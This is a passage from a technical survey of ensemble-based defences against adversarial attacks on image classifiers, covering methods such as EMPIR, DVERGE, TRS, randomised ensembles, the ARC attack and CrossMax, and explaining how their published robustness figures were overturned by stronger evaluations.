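so two bits allow only 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Earlier studies had found that such networks are harder to attack but less accurate on clean images. EMPIR combines one ordinary 32-bit network with two low-precision ones and takes a majority vote, which adds less than 25% to the computation and memory of a single network. In the CIFAR-10 version, both low-precision networks have two-bit internal values, one with four-bit and the other with two-bit weights.

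| CIFAR-10, budget 0.1 for the last three | One ordinary network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.54 | 72.56 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 13.38 | 48.51 |
| FGSM, one step | 10.28 | 20.45 |
| BIM, 40 steps | 11.97 | 24.59 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 10.69 | 13.55 |

Sen and colleagues highlight an average gain of 15.2 points over the four attacks. But an attacker would choose the strongest one, and the gain against PGD is less than 3 points. The table also contains two warning signs. The one-step attack did more damage to EMPIR than BIM, its 40-step version, did. And the ordinary network kept more than 10% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, although PGD normally reduces undefended networks to about 0% at a third of that budget.

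Neither rounding nor voting has a useful gradient. Sen and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, and for the vote they averaged the gradients of the members that chose the winning class. If the attack has already fooled one of the three members, the other two still win the vote, so the next step uses only their gradients and may undo the first success.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities and ran PGD on the result for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, less than a third of the budget in the original tests. The attack succeeded even though its loss was not ideal, since it included all three members when an attacker needs to fool only two.

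The original evaluations of the three defences had to be fixed in different ways. If an attack has a usable gradient but hasn't converged, larger steps, more steps or more starts will improve it, as happened with Pang and colleagues' ensemble. For the codewords, rounding errors had wiped out the gradient, so running the attack for longer would have done little, and the loss had to be rewritten. For EMPIR, it's unclear which change mattered more, because Tramèr and colleagues changed the stand-in for the vote and raised the number of steps at the same time.

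### Blocking transfer between members

Pang and colleagues' training did not make the members' weaknesses very different. Yang and colleagues made adversarial examples against one member of such an ensemble, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, and found that 60% to 70% of them also fooled another member. They also tested GAL, a 2019 method by Kariyappa and Qureshi that trains the members to have gradients pointing in different directions. More than 80% of adversarial examples still transferred between two of the three members of the GAL ensemble.

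DVERGE, Yang and colleagues' own method, targets transfer directly. Its training works as follows:

1. Take two training images, say a cat and a dog.
2. Alter the cat within a small budget until an inner layer of member j responds to it almost as it does to the dog. To a person the image still shows a cat, but member j tends to see a dog.
3. Train every other member to label the altered image "cat".
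4. Do the same with each member in the role of j, and choose a new layer at random in each pass through the data.

If x′ⱼ is the image altered to fool member j and y_s is the label of the image before the change, member i minimises

E Σ L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), y_s), summed over all j ≠ i.

Each member therefore learns to resist the adversarial examples of the others but not its own.

With three members, transfer fell to between 3% and 6%. This helped against attackers who could not see the weights. At a budget of 0.03, adversarial examples made against ordinary ensembles reduced a plain ensemble of three to 0% accuracy, while DVERGE kept 51.0%. DVERGE kept 23.8% when the attackers made their examples against DVERGE ensembles they had trained themselves. Meng and colleagues found a similar benefit from diversity when they tested several sets of image transformations against attackers unaware of the defence.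 On CIFAR-100, a mixed set had an error rate at least 20% lower than the next best option.

Under a white-box PGD attack with 50 steps and five random starts, the same DVERGE ensemble kept only 2.2% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03. When Yang and colleagues ran their attacks for up to 1,000 steps, white-box accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points, so the 50-step attack had largely converged. The attacker could nearly always find an example that fooled the whole ensemble, even though examples made against one member almost never fooled another.

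More members did help at small budgets. An ensemble of three DVERGE members kept 10.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, and an ensemble of eight kept 10.7% at 0.03. The larger ensemble therefore tolerated a budget about 1.5 times as large, close to the factor of √(8/3) ≈ 1.63 in the linear example. The comparison is rough, because the two ensembles were trained with different settings and real networks are not linear.

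### Orthogonal gradients are not enough

*TRS* (2021) explains why it is not enough to make the members' gradients point in different directions. Two networks can have orthogonal gradients at an image and very different ones a short distance away, and an attack with many steps will find the places where they line up. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that a targeted L2 attack transfers from one model to another:

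(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ).

ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean data, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model has for the attacker's target class on a clean image. S is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients, B the largest length of a gradient, and β a measure of how fast the gradients can change from place to place. The limit holds only for budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive.

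A larger denominator means less transfer. Going from aligned gradients (S = 1) to orthogonal ones (S = 0) lowers the bracket from 2 to 1.71, a reduction of only 15%, while halving B halves the whole term. This upper limit does not measure actual transfer, but it suggests that short gradients matter more than orthogonal ones.

TRS training therefore adds two penalties for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max ( ‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖ ).

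Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two members' losses, λₐ and λ_b are weights, and the maximum runs over all images within a small L∞ distance of the training image. The absolute value stops the members from scoring well with opposite gradients, which would make them contradict each other. Training uses a PGD search around every image to find the maximum, much as adversarial training does.

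The paper tested versions of the method with parts left out. These are percentages of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly under 50 steps of PGD:

| Training | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| TRS, similarity penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TRS, gradient length penalised only at the training image | 15.7 | 0.5 |
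| TRS, complete | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The version with only the similarity penalty comes closest to relying purely on different mistakes, and it has no robustness at all, although it kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack at a budget of 0.02, more than the complete method's 44.2%. Diversity does help somewhat once the gradients are short. Further tests in the paper found that both penalties mattered and that the penalty on gradient length contributed slightly more.

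### Adding adversarial training

Even the complete TRS method keeps only 15.1% at a budget of 0.02, well below 8/255. Yang and colleagues compared DVERGE with adversarial training, and with a combination of the two, on ensembles of the same small networks:

| Training | Clean, three members | Budget 0.01, three members | Budget 0.03, three members | Budget 0.03, eight members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
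| Ordinary | 93.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 37.4 | 2.2 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 69.1 | 48.2 | 48.9 |
| Both | 81.4 | 71.4 | 44.1 | 40.8 |

At 0.03, nearly all the robustness comes from adversarial training. Adding DVERGE improves clean accuracy and helps slightly at the smallest budget, but at 0.03 it lowers accuracy by 4 points with three members and 8 points with eight. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the networks' limited capacity. A network that uses more of its capacity to differ from the others has less left for robustness, and the DVERGE part of the loss has more weight in larger ensembles. Extra members hardly help adversarial training either, since going from three to eight adds 0.7 points.

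The comparison isn't a clean test of diversity, though. For adversarial training alone, Yang and colleagues made the training examples against the whole ensemble, but for the combination they made them against each member separately. They report that each choice worked best in its own case. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, had already found that this choice can matter. They trained pairs of a much larger network and attacked them at 8/255 with 500 steps of PGD:

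| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One wider adversarially trained network, about the size of two | 47% |
| Two networks adversarially trained separately, then averaged | 47% |
| Two networks adversarially trained as one ensemble | 52% |

Averaging two separately trained networks helps no more than using one wider network with the same number of weights. Training the pair as a single model gives another 5 points, apparently because the members learn to compensate for each other. The group examined this in an ensemble of four, trained without a loss term to encourage diversity. Under attack, the individual members had accuracies between 23.7% and 43.9%, and one had a clean accuracy of only 49.0%. Together they had 87.6% clean accuracy and 49.7% accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

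The advantage of joint training may be smaller than 5 points. The four-member ensemble's 49.7% comes from an attack that averages the members' separate losses and so avoids the softmax. A 20-step attack left that ensemble at 52%, the same as the pair. The published figures for the pair do not include the stronger, loss-averaging attack, which might lower its 52% too. Still, members that complement each other could plausibly add a few points, and the comparison suggests that this gain supplements adversarial training rather than replacing it.

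Later methods mostly build on that combination. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) uses boosting, which adds members one at a time to correct the weaknesses of the ensemble so far. It reports better results than earlier boosting methods and larger single models, but does not establish why boosting beats a larger model. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) trains ensembles of three networks on adversarial examples meant to fool every member as well as the ensemble. It attributes its higher robustness to these stronger training examples, so the gain comes from better adversarial training, although adversarial examples also transferred less between the members afterwards. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) proposes iGAT, an addition to existing ensemble defences, and reports improvements of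 up to 17%. This maximum does not show the typical gain, and a weak ensemble can improve and still be much less robust than a good adversarially trained network.

Work on codewords has continued, most recently with *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), which learns the codewords instead of fixing them in advance. An earlier successor, *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), reports up to 17.4 points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's defence. That comparison predates the attack that reduced the older defence's accuracy to under 5%. The paper also reports that adding adversarial training to its codes beats adversarial training alone by about 18 points. That gain is more than twice the gap between Grefenstette and colleagues' jointly trained pair and their single network, but confirming it would require an attack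 designed for the codes.

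## Ensembles that pick a member at random

An ensemble can draw one member at random for each image and return only that member's answer, instead of combining the answers of all its members. This takes no more computation than running a single network, and the attacker has to choose an altered image without knowing which member will classify it. But the ensemble has few members, so the attacker can check an image against all of them. Random image transformations create the same uncertainty, and they allow so many versions of an image that an attacker can only sample them.

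### Robust accuracy as an average

Suppose member i answers with probability αᵢ. The chance that the ensemble classifies an altered image x + δ correctly is

A(x + δ) = Σ αᵢ · [fᵢ(x + δ) = y],

where the bracket is 1 if member i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Robust accuracy is the average, over the test images, of the lowest value that A takes for any δ within the budget. An attack can therefore succeed in part. If three members are equally likely to answer and an altered image fools one of them, the image counts as two thirds correct.

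### The argument from game theory

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat adversarial defence as a game between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who chooses how to alter each image. They prove that the game has no stable outcome if each side makes one fixed choice and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering an image. The best attack pushes images near the border between two classes just across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip where those images land, but this moves the border, so a different attack becomes the best one.

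Choosing at random between an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one is a compromise. In the group's small example, the attacker can fool the ordinary classifier on eight points and the adversarially trained one on seven. Against an even mixture of the two, the attacker always succeeds on two points and succeeds half the time on nine others, for an average of 6.5 points.

The group's main theorem is that a suitable mixture beats any single fixed classifier, provided the attacker is penalised for altering images. If the attacker gains 1 for fooling the classifier and loses λ for altering the image, the theorem requires the mixture to use the original classifier with a probability above 1 − λ. The second classifier is then used with a probability below λ, so a change that fools only that classifier gains less on average than the penalty, and the attacker has no reason to make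 it. The usual tests don't penalise attackers for altering images, so the theorem does not cover them.

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture by adversarially training one network, making adversarial examples against it, and training a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. The mixture uses the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 55% robust accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, while clean accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, they reported 40% robust accuracy, compared with 26%.

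Their tests followed the best advice of the time. They ran PGD for 100 steps, checked that it had converged, and used the exact average over the two networks. Oddly, though, doubling the L2 budget from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the accuracy of adversarial training alone from 60% to 35%, but that of the mixture only from 60% to 53%.

### How attacking the average can fail

Two linear classifiers are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the ensemble picks each classifier half the time, and the attacker can change an image only by choosing a number t between −1.5 and 1.5. The right class leads the wrong class by a margin of 1 + t in the first classifier and 1 − t in the second.

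| Attacker's choice | First margin | Second margin | Average margin | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| t = −1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 50% |
| t = 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 50% |

The average margin is 1 for every t, so an attack on the averaged logits has zero gradient and the measured robust accuracy is 100%. But t = −1.5 fools the first classifier, which reduces the expected accuracy to 50%. The attacker can't do better because no t fools both classifiers. The first is fooled only when t is below −1, and the second only when t is above 1.

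The attack fails because it targets a different classifier from the one in use. An ensemble that averaged the two logits would classify this image correctly for every t, but this ensemble picks one member at random instead of averaging.

Averaging the two losses instead of the logits helps in this case. The average cross-entropy loss has zero gradient at t = 0 but rises towards both ends, so an attack from almost any random start finds the mistake. In other cases, maximising the average loss fails from every start. Suppose the attacker can make two separate changes of sizes a and b, with a² + b² at most 1.2², and the margins are 1 − a and 1 − b. With a = 1.2 and b = 0, the margins are −0.2 and 1, so the attack fools the first classifier, and the average loss is 0.56. With a and b equal and as large as allowed, both margins are 0.15, so the attack fools neither classifier, but the average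 loss is higher, at 0.62. An attack that maximises the average loss perfectly therefore picks the harmless change. Tramèr and colleagues warn about losses that are inconsistent in this way.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already cautioned that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

### Attacking the members in turn

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that PGD on the average loss can miss adversarial examples that exist, using a pair of classifiers like the first example above. They then propose an attack called ARC, which works on one member at a time:

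1. Start with the member most likely to answer. Approximate it by a linear model around the current image and find the nearest border with another class.
2. Add a step towards that border to the change found so far. Make the step large enough to fool this member if it really were linear, and then scale the total change to the permitted size.
3. Compute the exact expected accuracy over all members, and keep the new change only if accuracy has not gone up.
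4. Move on to the next member. After the last one, start again with new linear approximations.

PGD on the average loss has no equivalent of step 3, so it never checks how many members are wrong. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers with two classes, ARC always finds a change that fools at least one member if such a change exists and all members classify the original image correctly.

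They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence on four data sets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at an L∞ budget of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet). The single network is the adversarially trained member of the pair.

| Data set | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Random pair, PGD on average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
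| SVHN | 53.55 | 49.01 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 42.36 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 18.36 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 21.03 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The pair seems to gain 11 to 15 points over the single network under the PGD attack, but under the ARC attack it loses this gain on three of the four data sets and does slightly worse than its first member.

SVHN is the exception, but its 52.01% accuracy must be too high. When each network was attacked alone, the first failed on 51% of images and the second failed on all of them. If an attacker chooses which of the two to fool on each image, the ensemble's expected accuracy is at most 51%, whatever the weights.

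The second network is the weak point of this defence. It resists the first network's adversarial examples but not its own, so the two gradients tend to oppose each other and the averaged attack makes little progress. When the first network was picked at least 80% of the time, attacking it alone worked better than any of the averaged attacks that Dbouk and Shanbhag tried. Adding a random start and ten restarts didn't strengthen the averaged attack. The CIFAR-10 pair's accuracy was 62.95% with them and 61.10% without, as one would expect from an inconsistent loss.

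ARC also works on ensembles not designed for random choice. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks trained with DVERGE, Yang and colleagues' method for blocking transfer, and picked one at random to classify each input. Each network was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made against the others. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under PGD on the average loss, about as robust as adversarial training, but 14.88% under ARC.

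ARC's figures are still only upper bounds. Finding the best attack on a random ensemble is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) explains that this holds even for linear members, because finding the change that fools the most of them is equivalent to finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a set of points, which is known to be hard. This hardness gives little protection to an ensemble of three networks, because there are only seven groups of members to fool and an attacker can try each in turn.

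### When a random choice helps

A year later, the same pair worked out exactly when choosing between two classifiers at random is better than using one of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write η₁ and η₂ for the two failure rates under attack, which are 1 minus the robust accuracies. Let p be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same change. Choosing at random beats both classifiers exactly when

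p > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best choice is then always an even split, and the failure rate becomes

½ (η₁ + η₂ − p).

In the example with margins 1 + t and 1 − t, each classifier alone fails at this budget and no change fools both, so η₁, η₂ and p are all 1 and the failure rate is ½. In a more realistic case, two networks each have 50% robust accuracy and p is 10%. Choosing between them at random then gives 55% robust accuracy.

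The theorem explains why Pinot and colleagues' method fails. In the ARC results on CIFAR-10, the first network fails on about 58% of images and the second on 100%. Choosing between them at random would help only if p were above 42%, which is almost three quarters of the images on which the first network fails. The theorem also rules out their finding that a split of about 90 to 10 is the unique best choice. A useful random ensemble needs members that are about equally robust and that fail in ways no single change can exploit.

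Transfer makes the second condition hard to meet. In theory, four members that each fail on half the images could together fail on only 12.5%, if every change fooled just one of them. Measured gains are much smaller. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) picked at random among up to eight separately adversarially trained networks and gained less than 3 points under an L2 limit.

They then designed a training method, BARRE, to increase p without making the members much weaker. BARRE adversarially trains one network, copies it, and trains the copy on adversarial examples made against the random ensemble so far, including the copy. Each later member starts as a copy of the previous one. The table shows results, in percent, under ARC for ResNet-18 networks at 8/255. MRBoost, the boosting method from *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, averages its members' logits.

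| Model, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 80.96 | 48.72 | 1 |
| Four trained separately, one at random | 80.99 | 51.43 | 1 |
| Four trained with BARRE, one at random | 83.54 | 52.13 | 1 |
| Four trained with MRBoost, averaged | 85.07 | 52.15 | 4 |

Most of the 3.4-point gain in robustness comes from having four robust networks, and BARRE adds only 0.7 points. Picking a member at random nearly matches the averaged ensemble's robustness with a quarter of the computation per image, although the defender still has to store all four networks. It also guarantees that the ensemble is at least as robust as its worst member, which averaging logits does not, even if every member is robust.

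It is less clear whether these gains require randomness. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) reports conflicting findings in the literature on whether random classifiers beat fixed ones, and works out conditions under which each does well. Much of this theory covers only two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) extends it to more classes and concludes that randomness can play a crucial role there.

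Picking a member at random helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, and expected accuracy doesn't measure this. If an altered image fools half the members, four attempts will produce at least one wrong answer 94% of the time, whereas a fixed classifier would give the same answer every time. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defences against white-box attacks should avoid randomness where possible. They also find that removing it makes a defence easier to evaluate and does not weaken one that is truly robust.

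### A front end that misleads gradients

Random choice can make a bad evaluation worse if the members also mask their gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built such ensembles to study how AutoAttack fails. Their recipe is short:

1. Take a trained classifier, the backbone, and freeze its weights.
2. Put a small denoising network in front of it. A shortcut carries the image past the denoiser's layers, so what comes out is almost the same as what went in.
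3. Adversarially train only this front end, with a tiny learning rate of around 10⁻⁶, for at most one pass through the training data. Ordinary adversarial training takes dozens of passes.

The result keeps the backbone's clean accuracy and seems to resist attacks that use gradients. The method worked every time, on three data sets and several types of network. It also has none of the usual causes of gradient masking. The front end contains no rounding or long loops, and its shortcuts are normally added to help gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients during attacks and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10% to 30% of the values were close to zero, but the gradients still didn't lead to adversarial examples.

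The adaptive attack is a form of BPDA that skips the front end and uses only the backbone's gradients. The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with ResNet-18 backbones that had no adversarial training. Margins of error are up to 5 percentage points.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91 | 0 | 1 | not run |
| One network with a front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
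| Three networks, one at random | 92 | 2 | 76 | not run |
| Three with front ends, one at random | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Random choice stops Square Attack because a different network classifies the image each time. The output then varies even if the image stays the same, so the attack often keeps the wrong changes. PGD still works on the random ensemble without front ends, because the three networks have the same design and an adversarial example for one usually fools the others. With both front ends and random choice, the ensemble resists PGD and Square Attack, but BPDA shows that it has almost no robustness.

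The group got similar results on all three data sets. The table shows the results for random ensembles of three vision transformers with front ends, at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The last column gives the best RobustBench score that the group listed for comparison.

| Data set | No attack | AutoAttack | BPDA | Best RobustBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96 | 74 | 1 | 71.1 |
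| CIFAR-100 | 86 | 54 | 3 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet | 82 | 63 | 0 | 59.6 |

AutoAttack here means the package's version for randomised models, which contains only gradient attacks, and to which the group added Square Attack. Croce and Hein had averaged Square Attack over repeated runs when testing randomised models. The group apparently didn't, and doing so might have made the attack stronger. *PopSkipJump* (2021) describes a gradient-free attack designed for classifiers with random outputs, so randomness is not a general defence against gradient-free attacks.

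Randomness alone was not enough to stop AutoAttack. The group adversarially trained three networks of different designs and built ensembles that picked among them at random, without front ends. These ensembles kept 64% to 67% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 29% to 47% under AutoAttack, slightly below the average robust accuracy of their members.

### What a high AutoAttack score can hide

The largest errors came from adding front ends to backbones that already had some adversarial training. For these models, the adaptive attack was a transfer attack. The group ran AutoAttack's gradient attacks on the backbone alone, then passed the resulting images to the full model. All the tests used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, but the backbones had been trained with different budgets.

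| Backbone's training budget | No attack, ensemble | AutoAttack, one model | Transfer, one model | AutoAttack, ensemble | Transfer, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | 92.2 | 56.4 | 32.6 | 89.0 | 35.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 43.6 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

The first ensemble scores 90.8% under AutoAttack, more than 15 points above the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, but its true robust accuracy is at most about 18%. AutoAttack also ranks the three ensembles in the wrong order. The one with the weakest adversarial training scores highest, but the transfer attack shows that it is the least robust. Leaderboard scores can therefore be wrong about which of two defences is better, as well as about how robust each one is.

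RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so none of these ensembles could have topped its ranking. But someone could still run AutoAttack on a random defence independently and compare the result with the leaderboard. Boytsov and colleagues had made this kind of mistake. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints only an easily missed warning and suggests its other version, which has no gradient-free attack. Researchers continue to propose such defences. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, which draws several members for each prediction, appeared at a security workshop in June 2026.

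The results showed the usual warning signs of gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks reduced the accuracy of the single models with front ends more than gradient attacks did. Accuracy also fell slowly as the attack budget grew, and it stayed above zero even when the attacker could replace the whole image.

A simple calculation also shows that the 90.8% accuracy is too high. The single model with the same kind of backbone keeps only 15.2% accuracy under the transfer attack. If each of the three members is about that weak, an attacker can target just one of them. Even if the other two classify every image correctly, the ensemble's expected accuracy is then only (15.2 + 100 + 100)/3, or about 72%.

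## The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* combines several ideas that had already failed separately. The defence gives a network noisy copies of an image at several sizes, treats the network's layers as an ensemble, and combines their predictions with a new rule called CrossMax. Fort and Lakshminarayanan published it in August 2024 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop later that year. They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training.

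In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) write that if that robustness were real, the method would be a new route to robustness alongside adversarial training, provable bounds and randomised smoothing. It would also take little compute, since it needs only a short period of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues' attacks reduced the released version's accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version.

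### Four sizes in one input

The defence prepares a 32 by 32 pixel image as follows:

1. Make copies that are 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and keep one at 32.
2. Add random noise to each copy, enlarge the small ones back to 32 by 32, and add noise again.
3. Shift each copy at random by up to 3 pixels, and slightly change its contrast and the strength of its colours.
4. Stack the four copies. Each has three colour channels, so the network receives one image with 12 channels.

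Earlier defences that used transformed copies classified each copy separately and then combined the answers. Here the network takes all four copies as input at once and learns during training how to combine them.

The noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give its standard deviation as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, for pixel values from 0 to 1. That is about 26 or 51 levels out of 255, compared with a perturbation budget of 8.

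Shrinking the image also weakens some attacks. Suppose each value in the 4-pixel copy is the average of a block of 64 original pixels. If an attacker changes each of those pixels by 8 levels with random signs, the changes mostly cancel and the average moves by only about one level. If the attacker raises all 64 by 8 levels, the average also rises by 8. An attack on the smaller copies therefore needs broad patches of light or colour, which are more likely to resemble something a person would recognise. Fine-grained changes still reach the network through the full-sized copy.

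Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision. People normally recognise an object from a stream of views, because their eyes keep moving. The smallest movements, called microsaccades, cover about 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The centre of the eye resolves details of about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest microsaccade shifts the image by at least one "pixel". Larger movements carry an object between the sharp centre of vision and the edges, where the eye sees less detail and less colour. The defence's random shifts, different image sizes and colour changes imitate these effects.

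Microsaccades are usually thought to keep the image from fading on the retina. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that they also make vision robust. As possible support, they cite evidence that adversarial images can partly fool people who see them only very briefly. However, the comparison with a white-box defence is loose, because nobody can compute gradients through a human eye.

For most experiments, they started from ResNet152, a large standard network pretrained on ImageNet. They replaced its first layer with one that accepts 12 channels and its last layer with one for the CIFAR classes, then trained the whole network for a few passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had to be small because higher rates could give good clean accuracy without robustness. The best rate they found was 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. Measured robustness peaked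 early in training and then declined.

Boytsov and colleagues also used a tiny learning rate and very little training for their front ends, which seemed robust only because they gave gradient attacks misleading gradients. This similarity is a reason to test the 2024 defence's gradients carefully, although the two designs differ and it doesn't prove that the defence has the same flaw.

### Layers that still see the right class

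The second part of the defence is based on an experiment with the inner layers of a ResNet152. Fort and Lakshminarayanan froze the network and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on each layer. They then made 128 adversarial images at 8/255 that changed the network's final output to a chosen wrong class.

The probes on most layers remained almost as accurate as before. Accuracy collapsed and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the last few layers. If the attack made the full network classify a dog as a car, most of its layers still represented a dog.

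A larger experiment attacked the probes themselves, using 512 images for each of several layers, including layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. Accuracy fell to 0% at the attacked layer, but the damage was mostly limited to nearby layers. The layers fell roughly into an early, a middle and a late group, and an attack on one group usually did not fool the other two.

An attack can fool layer 10 without fooling layer 43, even though everything layer 43 receives has passed through layer 10. The output of layer 10 must therefore still contain enough information to identify the true class. The attack fools the simple linear probe that reads this output, but the later layers can still extract the right answer from it.

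Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, found a similar effect in two smaller networks on CIFAR-10. They recorded each layer's average output for each class, then classified an image at a given layer by the class with the most similar average. Their attack at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of the networks alone to about 5%. A method that detected suspicious images and classified them by a vote among three middle layers raised this to 44.17% on one network and 46.1% on the other. On clean images, the method's accuracy was 82.77% and 80.01%, about 9 and 12 points lower than that of the networks alone.

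Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary networks have some inherent robustness, and compare their 46.1% with 50.74% for adversarial training. But their attack targeted the normal output and ignored the detector and the middle layers, so the result shows only that attacks transfer poorly between layers. Low transfer between members did not protect Yang and colleagues' DVERGE ensemble from an attack on all its members at once.

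Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked an ensemble of layers jointly. Without the multi-resolution input, CrossMax over the layers kept some accuracy up to a budget of 5/255, while the last layer alone and the mean of the layers' logits lost all accuracy at around 3/255. The improvement is clear, but 5/255 is still below the usual budget of 8/255.

### How CrossMax works

Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted a rule that no single overconfident member could dominate. They compare it to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so exaggerating a bid brings no advantage. In CrossMax, the members are the bidders, and each class's score is based on its second-highest, k-th highest or median bid. This also makes the ensemble harder to attack, because the member that supplies this bid can change as the image changes.

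The rule has three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit. Its favourite class now has a score of 0 and the others are negative.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the members' scores. The class with the highest result wins.

The following example has three classes, A, B and C. The correct class is A, but an attacker has made the third member of the ensemble score B much higher than the other classes.

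| Member | Logits for A, B, C | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
| Second | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Third (fooled) | 0, 20, 0 | −20, 0, −20 | −20, 0, −17 |
| Combined | mean: 3.00, 8.67, 0.33 | | median: 0, −1, −2 |

The mean of the logits picks B, because the fooled member's 20 outweighs everything else. CrossMax picks A.

A plain median of the original logits would also pick A here, with scores of 4, 3 and 0, so the example does not show what the two subtractions add. Step 1 prevents a member from changing the medians by adding a constant to all its logits. Adding 100, for example, would not change the member's own prediction but would give it the highest logit for every class.

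Step 2 also makes a class's final score equal to the median of the members' scores for it minus the highest, so CrossMax favours classes that the members score similarly, even if those scores are low. Suppose three members each give a different class their top score, score the other two 1 point lower, and score a fourth class 10 points below the top. The fourth class wins with a final score of 0, while the others get −1, although every member gives it the lowest score. If all the members were identical, every class would get 0 and CrossMax could not choose between them.

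Such failures seem uncommon on ordinary images. Applying CrossMax to the layers of the multi-resolution network lowered clean accuracy from 89.17% to 87.14% on CIFAR-10 and left it unchanged at about 65.7% on CIFAR-100.

To combine scores across layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the k-th highest score instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate and the median would often come from one of them. The released code uses k = 3. In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis that reproduced the defence, Jabary (2025) found k = 2 slightly better overall, though k = 3 was 0.1 points better on CIFAR-10.

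### Ten ordinary networks

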